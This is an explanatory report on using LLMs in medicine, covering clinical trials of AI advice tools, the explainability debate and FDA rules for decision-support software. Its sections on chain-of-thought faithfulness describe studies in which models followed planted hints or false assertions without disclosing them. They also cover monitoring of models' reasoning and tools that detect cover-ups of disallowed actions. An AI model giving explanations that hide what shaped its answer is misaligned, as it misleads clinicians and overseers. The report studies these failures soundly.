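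Nobody knows why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that Goh and colleagues did not test either explanation. The type of task may also matter. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case.

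Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (Scientific Frontline, May 2026) reported that an LLM had outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, some of them based on real emergency room data. The researchers concluded that such models deserve clinical trials. That is a sensible next step, because accuracy on past records doesn't show what happens when doctors use a model while treating patients.

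### The safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has run the largest tests with real patients. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year-long supervised internship. As a clinician fills in a patient's record, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends it to an LLM. A green light means no concerns, yellow means there is optional advice, and red means the clinician must read a warning before going on.

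*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which then ran on GPT-4o. Independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. The paper reports the relative reduction in each kind of error and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, which together imply the underlying error rates. For example, the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits, a fall of 5.5 percentage points in the error rate. That was a 16% reduction, so the rate without the tool must have been about 35%.

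| Type of error | Relative reduction | Implied rate without the tool | Implied rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 57% | 49% |

By these reviewers' standards, errors were common with or without AI. But the reviewers saw only the records, so if a red light prompted a clinician to write down something she had already asked the patient, the visit would look better even though the care was the same. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. More than 60% of patients gave no answer. Several team members worked at Penda or at OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4o.

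*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network, which looked at patients' health. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients whose clinicians had been randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult, again running on GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

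Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They can't entirely rule out a larger one, because their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, and treatment failed for only about 20 per 1,000 without the tool.

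The records did improve. Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Better records may lead to better health later, but that effect is hard to detect over two weeks in generally low-risk patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death would take more than 100,000 patients.

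Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the LLM's red warnings. They rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. None of the 33 serious adverse events in the trial, including six deaths, appeared to result from the tool. But clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the reviewed cases, so the trial provides little evidence of what would happen if they always did.

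### Members of the public

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no clinician to filter its advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of use with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant got one or two of ten invented medical scenarios. For each scenario, they had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which were current when the experiment ran in autumn 2024 but are now well out of date. The control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly search engines and health websites.

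The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| LLM names one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| LLM alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used an LLM named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

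Information was lost at two points in these conversations. The LLMs named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation, often because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and in nine of those the participant never supplied the missing symptoms. Participants then failed to pick out the right suggestion from the LLMs' answers, which offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct.

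The participants were only partly at fault. Patients don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask. The LLMs were also poor at judging urgency even when given all the facts, and Llama 3 was wrong more than half the time. However, the participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might try harder than someone paid £2.25 for an online task.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, a chatbot that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand while a doctor watched. AMIE took a history, suggested possible diagnoses, and sent a summary to the clinician.

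The final diagnosis, taken from the patient's chart eight weeks after the visit, was in AMIE's list for 88 of 98 patients (90%). It was in the top three for 75% and first for 56%. Specialists who compared AMIE's diagnoses with those of the patients' own clinicians, without knowing which were which, saw no significant difference in quality. They rated the treatment plans as similarly safe, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money.

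This result is much better than the UK experiment's, but the two aren't directly comparable because Brodeur and colleagues scored AMIE's list, not what patients concluded from it. The comparison with clinicians also has possible biases in both directions. AMIE had only a text chat, whereas the clinicians could examine the patient. But the clinicians also received AMIE's suggestions before the visit, and in just over half the cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so a clinician who had read AMIE's list might have been more inclined to choose a diagnosis from it.

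The supervising doctors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations for safety reasons. By the rule of three, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. Staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems, so the rate could be higher among people who use a chatbot at home.

### Why exam scores are a poor guide

LLMs now get nearly perfect marks on medical licensing exams, but Bean and colleagues found that those marks hardly predicted how well people did with the LLMs' help. They tested the LLMs on 236 exam questions about the same conditions as the scenarios they gave participants. In several cases, an LLM scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got the matching scenario right.

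Test questions and answers circulate online, so LLMs may be repeating answers from their training data instead of working them out. For this reason, Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios, and Goh and colleagues used cases that had never been public. GPT-4 still did very well on those cases, so leaked questions can't explain all of the LLMs' success. The Prof. Valmed tool got only a third of its trial cases right, even though they came from published reports.

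Exam writers also do much of the diagnostic work in advance by deciding which facts to include. A question about the woman with chest pain might say that a 59-year-old with diabetes has had 40 minutes of pressure in the centre of her chest, with sweating and nausea, and ask which of five actions should come first. The woman herself might type that her chest feels tight and ask if it could be stress. Several people in the UK experiment asked closed questions like that, which narrowed the answers they got. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that diagnosing from incomplete information is a central clinical skill, and that people are still better at it than AI.

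A model can give a good final answer even when its earlier reasoning is weak. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that recent LLMs were accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diagnoses. Doctors need that list early, because it determines which tests they order.

Simulating patients doesn't solve the problem. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, the simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Across scenarios, the simulated scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human scores.

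Finally, small changes in wording can change an LLM's advice, which a single exam question won't reveal. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, to the LLM in very similar words. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. False details in a question can also mislead LLMs. The Alzheimer's review cites research in which LLMs elaborated on made-up clinical information in up to 82% of cases.

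### Compared with whom?

A hospital that rejected every tool that sometimes makes a serious mistake would be holding tools to a standard that no clinician meets. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of the Kenyan visits without AI, and notes written by people also leave things out.

Comparing models with the average clinician is fairer, but the result depends on the clinician and the task. GPT-4 beat US doctors on Goh and colleagues' written cases, AMIE roughly matched a Boston practice on diagnosis, and Prof. Valmed did no better than a mixed group of European doctors. Error counts also don't show how the errors are distributed. A fault in a widely used model can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, far more than one doctor's bad habit would.

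Some people argue that LLMs should be compared with no care at all. This argument is strongest where doctors are scarce. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. A tool that is worse than a good doctor could still help people who will never see one. But none of these trials tested an LLM against no help, and in rich countries the realistic alternative is usually a search engine or a health website. In the UK experiment, people who used those were better at identifying what might be wrong than people who used an LLM.

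## Does a medical AI system need to be explainable?

A narrow medical AI tool with a well-measured error rate can be used without an explanation, much as doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. The case is harder for general-purpose LLMs because nobody has a good bound on how often their open-ended answers are wrong. A reliable account of how they reached an answer would therefore be valuable, but the explanations they generate often omit factors that changed the answer. Explanations have also mostly failed to help clinicians tell good AI advice from bad.

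### The case for models people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow. The HEART score for chest pain is a good example because a doctor can see what it leaves out. It has no item for a recent long flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot in the lung, so a doctor who learns of such a flight knows to consider it separately.

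Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program used in US courts to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but Rudin reports that three if-then rules using only age and the number of past crimes are equally accurate. Short rules also leave less room for typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

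Rudin thinks that adding an explanation to a black box is a poor substitute for a model people can understand directly. The usual method is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the black box. If it disagrees with the black box in one case in ten, its explanations are wrong in those cases, and the user doesn't know which cases they are.

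An imitation can also make the right predictions for the wrong reasons. Suppose a black box uses the number of drugs patients take to predict which of them will return to hospital. Older people tend to take more drugs, so a second model could imitate the black box fairly well using age alone. A doctor would then read that a patient is at high risk because she is 85, although the black box never used her age.

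Rudin rejects the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data such as ages and blood test results, where each variable already has a meaning. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by examining its models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

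This argument is convincing for risk scores but weaker for images and language. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though some of those models can be made partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Nobody has built a readable model that can do what a current LLM does. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language models whose internal connections are mostly set to zero, which makes them easier to follow. To match an ordinary LLM, such a model would have to be much larger, which is impractical for now. A hospital that followed Rudin's advice strictly could keep the HEART score but would have to do without LLMs in diagnosis and treatment.

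### The case for testing instead

Some philosophers reply that medicine itself rarely meets this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. A doctor who adjusts a drug for a frail patient with several diseases may be unable to explain the judgement behind it, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently.

Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Researchers also ran a trial giving high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped it early because the people taking the supplements had more cancer and a higher death rate.

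On this view, whether a system works matters more than whether it can be explained, and a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand will miss more disease. Regulators should restrict each system to tasks on which it has proved accurate, and hospitals should keep checking its accuracy.

In a well-known case, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept their death rate down. A hospital that relied on the network to decide whom to admit could have sent home people in serious danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate but transparent model because they could correct the weight it gave to asthma.

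Defenders of black boxes point out that the network's prediction was right for patients who got the usual care. They argue, fairly, that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care, which nobody had tested it for. But a trial might have revealed the danger only after patients were harmed, whereas someone reading a transparent model could spot it beforehand.

The argument for testing also assumes that testing can produce a useful error rate. It did for IDx-DR, but it has not for LLMs that give open-ended advice, so the comparison with lithium works well for the eye classifier but poorly for a general-purpose chatbot.

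### What a heat map shows

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes a more practical objection. It argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver the hoped-for gains in clinicians' trust, transparency and bias reduction when a clinician has to decide about one patient.

For medical images, a common kind of explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the result. In the simplest method, the software takes the classifier's score for a diagnosis, such as a collapsed lung, and computes how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

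$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

Here $s$ is the score and $x_{ij}$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. Pixels with high values of $M_{ij}$ appear in red. These maps tend to be speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.

A heat map shows where in an image the network responded, but not which feature it responded to. Suppose a map of a chest X-ray is red over the upper left lung, where there is a thin rim of air and a drain that a doctor has already put in. The map could look much the same whether the network recognised the air or learned that drains go with collapsed lungs. If it relies on the drain, it could miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

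In an example from Rudin, a network's saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost identical on the same photograph of a dog. This can happen because many saliency methods tend to highlight edges, whatever the label. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for the wrong label would have looked just as convincing.

In a 2018 test, researchers scrambled the weights of image classifiers, which destroyed what the networks had learned. Some kinds of heat map barely changed, so they can't have been showing what the networks had learned.

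Heat maps are more useful for finding possible faults in a network than for ruling them out. If a map highlights a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, the developers have good reason to look for the kind of shortcut that Zech and colleagues found in pneumonia detectors. But even if the map highlights the lung, the network may be using the wrong feature of it.

### When a model writes its own reasons

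An LLM can write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Unlike a heat map, this text can help produce the answer, because every later token depends on the text so far. But the answer may also depend on factors that don't appear in the reasoning.

Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with chest pain that she has probably strained a muscle, because she has been lifting boxes. This explanation is faithful only if the lifting affected the chatbot's advice. Barez and colleagues also require that the explanation leave out no important cause. If the chatbot would have given more urgent advice to a man with the same symptoms, an explanation that mentions only the boxes may sound sensible but is unfaithful.

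Researchers test whether a model's written explanation reflects how it reached its answer by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer to every example question was in the same position in the list of options. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations supported whichever answer they had chosen and never mentioned the pattern.

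Later models trained to reason did somewhat better. When researchers put an answer in the question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old. Doctors also don't always mention a referral letter when they follow its suggestion, and some researchers think such tests overstate the problem.

In at least one simple case, researchers have looked inside a model and confirmed a mismatch between its explanation and its computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, part of the network did something like recalling roughly what numbers near 36 and 60 add up to. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. The sum was right, but the explanation left out the approximate step.

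Medical researchers often overlook that a model's written reasoning may not be a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%), the method or the safety argument relied on the written reasoning being a true account, compared with 21.7% of all the papers. GPT-4o did the initial sorting, but Barez and colleagues added manual checks for the medical papers.

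Barez and colleagues also consider the view that written reasoning is more trustworthy on hard problems. If a model can't solve a problem in one step, it has to work through it in text, so the text is more likely to affect the answer. This seems plausible, and it is a reason to check faithfulness task by task.

### Tests on medical questions

Three tests from 2026 did this for medicine. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions, adding a hint that a particular wrong option was correct. Without the hint, all three models had answered at least 86% of the questions correctly. With it, ChatGPT chose the wrong option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two almost never did.

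A second experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is less convincing. They had the models quote the parts of each question they relied on, then blanked out one quoted passage at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which Afolabi and colleagues take as a sign that the stated reasons often didn't determine the answers. But exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. A good doctor might name the same rare syndrome without knowing about the hair.

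They also report that blanking out passages helped more often than it hurt. This compares two very unequal groups, because blanking could only help on questions a model had first got wrong, and ChatGPT had got only eight wrong. Overall, accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, ran a much larger test of 8,627 questions. They added either made-up clinical evidence for a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the wrong answer was right. For 1,153 of the questions, they then checked whether the models mentioned the added sentence.

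| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong answer after false evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong answer after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Visible answer did not mention the false evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Visible answer did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than false evidence did, and the models mentioned it less often. When GPT-5.4 did not mention the assertion, it still followed it in 61% of its answers. So in roughly half of all its answers to those 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4 followed the false assertion without mentioning it.

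A false statement that seemed to come from an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer by 71 percentage points, while one that seemed to come from the patient raised it by only four. This offers some protection against patients' mistaken guesses, but much less against a wrong diagnosis that one doctor wrote down and others copied into later notes.

The models' working mentioned the added sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, more often than their final answers did. But Linzmayer and Elhadad counted any restatement of the false evidence as a mention, even if the model did not present it as the reason for its choice, so the working may not have been fully faithful. Still, a second LLM that was told what to look for caught 78% of the corrupted decisions when it read an open model's working, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It caught at most 32% from the visible answers. The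 companies behind the leading closed models withhold the full working, so a doctor using one of them usually sees only the less informative text.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinically important words in exam questions and checked whether the model's reasoning changed too. When they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, the small model Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute illness and gave the same answer. Across the models whose reasoning was visible, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

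Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the unchanged answers were usually not mistakes. It is worrying, though, that the written reasoning so often didn't reflect the edit. Removing that reasoning didn't make the models less accurate, and corrupting it had almost no effect on accuracy. But most of these models were small and are far behind current ones, so the 72.9% figure is a poor guide to what a leading LLM would do.

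### Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Doctors might benefit from an unfaithful explanation if it made them think harder, or ignore a faithful one and gain nothing. Finding out whether explanations help therefore requires testing clinicians with and without them.

The best-known trial is *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Jabbour and colleagues. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

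Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline when they saw an ordinary model's predictions and explanations. Some of that gain came from the predictions, so the explanations added less than that. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from this warning, a clinician had to notice it, realise that bone density is little help in diagnosing pneumonia, and then distrust the prediction. Jabbour thinks developers need better ways to show clinicians why a model made a decision. Telling clinicians that the model was unreliable for patients over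 80 might have worked better, but someone would first have had to discover this.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for heat maps. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons alone | 82.5% |
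| With the AI prediction | 87.7% |
| With the prediction and a heat map | 88.5% |

The further 0.8-point gain with the map was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, the gain amounts to seven more correct readings out of 875. The surgeons also saw the map last, so the gain could have come from another look at the scan.

Clinicians often like explanations more than these results justify. In another survey covered by the review, 97 clinicians gave heat maps high ratings for clarity and trust, but the survey didn't measure whether the maps improved their decisions. The review judged only eight studies (15.7%) to be at low risk of bias.

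Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that explanations had less consistent effects than the AI's correctness and clinicians' existing views of AI. Clinicians did worse when the AI was wrong.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians who were given explanations were better at accepting correct AI recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But it also cites studies in which clinicians relied on AI too much, particularly when they found the explanations very reassuring or had little time. Some explanations may be easier to check than others. For example, a doctor can look up a potassium level that a tool gives as a reason, but can't look up why it highlighted part of an X-ray in red.

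Doctors' trust in an AI system is a poor measure of whether its explanations are good. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* notes that a well-designed explanation may partly make up for the trust a system loses by being unreliable. That might help the company selling the system, but patients are safer if doctors stop trusting a system that keeps making mistakes.

### What explanations are still good for

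*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve clinicians' working knowledge of a black box, increase the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The evidence that explanations increase accuracy is mixed. The other two benefits are more plausible if clinicians know how rough the approximation is. Otherwise, a clinician could sincerely give a patient a reason that had nothing to do with why the AI made its recommendation.

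Explanations are probably most useful to the people who build and check AI. An engineer can look at thousands of heat maps and notice that many highlight the same corner of the image. A few misleading maps don't matter much, because the engineer only needs a suspicion to test. A misleading map matters more to a doctor, who has only the one map for the patient being treated. Ghassemi takes a similar view, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

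Patients may also want reasons so that they can challenge a decision, whatever the law requires. Suppose a hospital's software gives the woman with chest pain a low priority because her record wrongly lists her as 29 instead of 59. If she learns that her age counted heavily, she can correct the record. Knowing only that the software has a 5% error rate would not help her find the mistake. This is a good argument for interpretable risk scores, but a weaker one for explanations that might name the wrong factor.

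Patients may be able to give informed consent without knowing how a model works. People agree to take lithium after hearing about its benefits, side effects and alternatives. For an AI tool, the equivalent information is how often it misses disease in people like them and whether a doctor will check the result.

A model's written reasons can also be useful as medical claims, even if they misdescribe how the model reached its answer. If an LLM writes that chest pressure with sweating can be a sign of a heart attack, a doctor can judge whether that is true and whether it fits the patient. But checking the stated reasons won't reveal an influence that the model left out, such as an old misdiagnosis in the notes.

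People also need enough knowledge to judge an explanation. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a clear, confident answer can persuade a patient even if it is poor.

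### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on a model's own explanation of its advice by studying its internal activity. They might look for the pattern that represents "this patient has diabetes", suppress it, and see whether the advice changes. If it does, diabetes probably affected the advice, regardless of the explanation the model gave.

If the advice stays the same after researchers suppress a pattern inside the model, the result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues explain that LLMs often have several routes to the same answer, so when researchers block one, another may take over. Suppressing a pattern can also disturb other parts of the computation. The most detailed methods are hard to apply to large models, while those that need less compute give only a coarse picture or show only correlations.

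Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. This work includes tools that directly monitor a model's internal activity. Lindsey says improving, evaluating and deploying these tools is increasingly urgent. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering.

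One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, a doctor reading a model's reasoning will see less of how it reached its answer, even as the answers improve.

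The new tools mainly detect misbehaviour, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions. A tool that showed which facts in a patient's record had led to a recommendation would need its own tests on medical cases. Most hospitals couldn't run such a tool, because companies with closed models don't give customers access to the models' internal activity. The Belgian hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could try, but it would need specialists that few hospitals employ.

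## Which generative AI tools need a regulator's approval?

A generative AI tool needs a regulator's approval only if it counts as a medical device, and that depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. The same LLM could power an ambient scribe that no US regulator reviews and a chest-pain adviser that a company can't legally sell without review. In the United States, much of the software that advises doctors is exempt if the doctors can check the basis of its advice, so a black-box product can lose its exemption. The European Union has no such exemption, and the United Kingdom is rewriting its rules.

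### The four US criteria

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded five kinds of software from the US legal definition of a medical device. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), list them in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*: administrative support for healthcare facilities, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the storage and display of data, and some clinical decision support.

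Decision support is exempt only if it meets all four criteria below. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them.

| Criterion | What the maker must intend |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment that measures the body |
| Medical information | It displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines |
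| Recommendations | It supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment |
| Independent review | The professional can review the basis of the advice, and so does not rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient |

Software that analyses medical images always fails the inputs criterion, however accurate or easy to understand it is. IDx-DR and the other image classifiers therefore needed FDA review, mostly for 510(k) clearance or De Novo authorisation.

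The same criterion applies to generative models. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis. A company can sell this tool without review, but a tool that analyses the scan itself needs authorisation. So an LLM that drafts a report from the woman's chest X-ray is a regulated device, while one that summarises the radiologist's written findings may not be.

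The FDA makes a similar distinction for measurements. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that interprets it is a device.

LLMs can also have trouble meeting the medical information criterion. The FDA expects that information to come from well-understood and accepted sources, such as textbooks, guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. An LLM that answers from its training draws on text of all kinds, and nobody can trace a given answer back to a source. An assistant that first retrieves the relevant guideline and answers from it has a stronger case for meeting the criterion.

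### When a doctor has to be able to check the reasons

For software to meet the independent review criterion, the FDA recommends that the company describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of any clinical studies. The software should also show the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing information.

Two of the FDA's examples show how a product can fail to qualify for the exemption. One tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests what to do after a mammogram. The FDA considers it a device, partly because the doctor can't find out which variables most influenced its suggestions. The other ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, but it doesn't supply the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. A similar tool for cancer drugs does both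 and is exempt.

It is unclear whether an LLM would pass, because the guidance mentions AI only as one possible technique and doesn't discuss LLMs. The result depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical evidence for a recommendation, an LLM could pass by citing a guideline and quoting the relevant lines of the patient's record, since the doctor can read both. If it means whatever led the software to the recommendation, most LLMs would probably fail, because the reasons they write often omit something that changed their recommendation.

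The cancer-drug example fits the first reading and the mammogram example fits the second. A company could reasonably argue for the first reading, since it gives the doctor something to check. But a doctor who confirms that a guideline supports the advice still won't know whether an old misdiagnosis in the notes influenced it.

A product that fails the criterion can still be sold, but it counts as a device, so the company has to take it through the FDA. Makers of image classifiers did this with measured error rates, but the maker of an LLM that gives open-ended advice has no comparable figure. An LLM's opacity can therefore bring it under the FDA's rules, and its lack of a correctness guarantee then makes authorisation hard to get.

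### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a small correction on January 29. The biggest change concerns software that gives the doctor one specific output instead of a list of options. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was a device. The FDA now intends to use "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. The tool is still legally a device, but the FDA does not plan to enforce the device rules against its maker.

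*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA can withdraw this discretion later. For now, the discretion has the same effect for developers as an exemption.

The FDA's examples come in pairs, in which a small change brings the software back under its oversight.

| Enforcement discretion | Still under FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
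| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and past treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

In the first three pairs, the difference is urgency. The FDA reasons that a doctor who must act quickly has too little time to review the basis of the advice, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the cutoff between 24 hours and the longer periods the FDA accepts is unclear.

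Lawyers disagree about the FDA's change on urgency, but Gonzalez and Newberger are right that little has changed in practice. The 2022 guidance treated time-critical use as a failure of the recommendations criterion. The FDA has removed that language, which the National Law Review lists as one way the agency loosened its position. But urgency still counts against software under the independent review criterion, and a tool has to meet all four criteria to be exempt. Moving urgency to that criterion also keeps urgent tools out of the new enforcement discretion, which excuses only a failure of the recommendations criterion.

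For the woman with chest pain, an LLM that helps her doctor estimate her risk of heart disease over the coming years might need no review. But the FDA's examples of devices include software that uses a patient's reported heart tracing and blood enzyme results to judge whether they may be having a heart attack.

The FDA also relaxed its disclosure requirements. Companies can describe their general approach at a level of detail that suits the user, and put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the doctor. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this because the 2022 requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet" for some products. The change also protects trade secrets. However, a doctor can learn very little from a short description of how an LLM works about why it gave this advice for this patient.

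### The argument over looser rules

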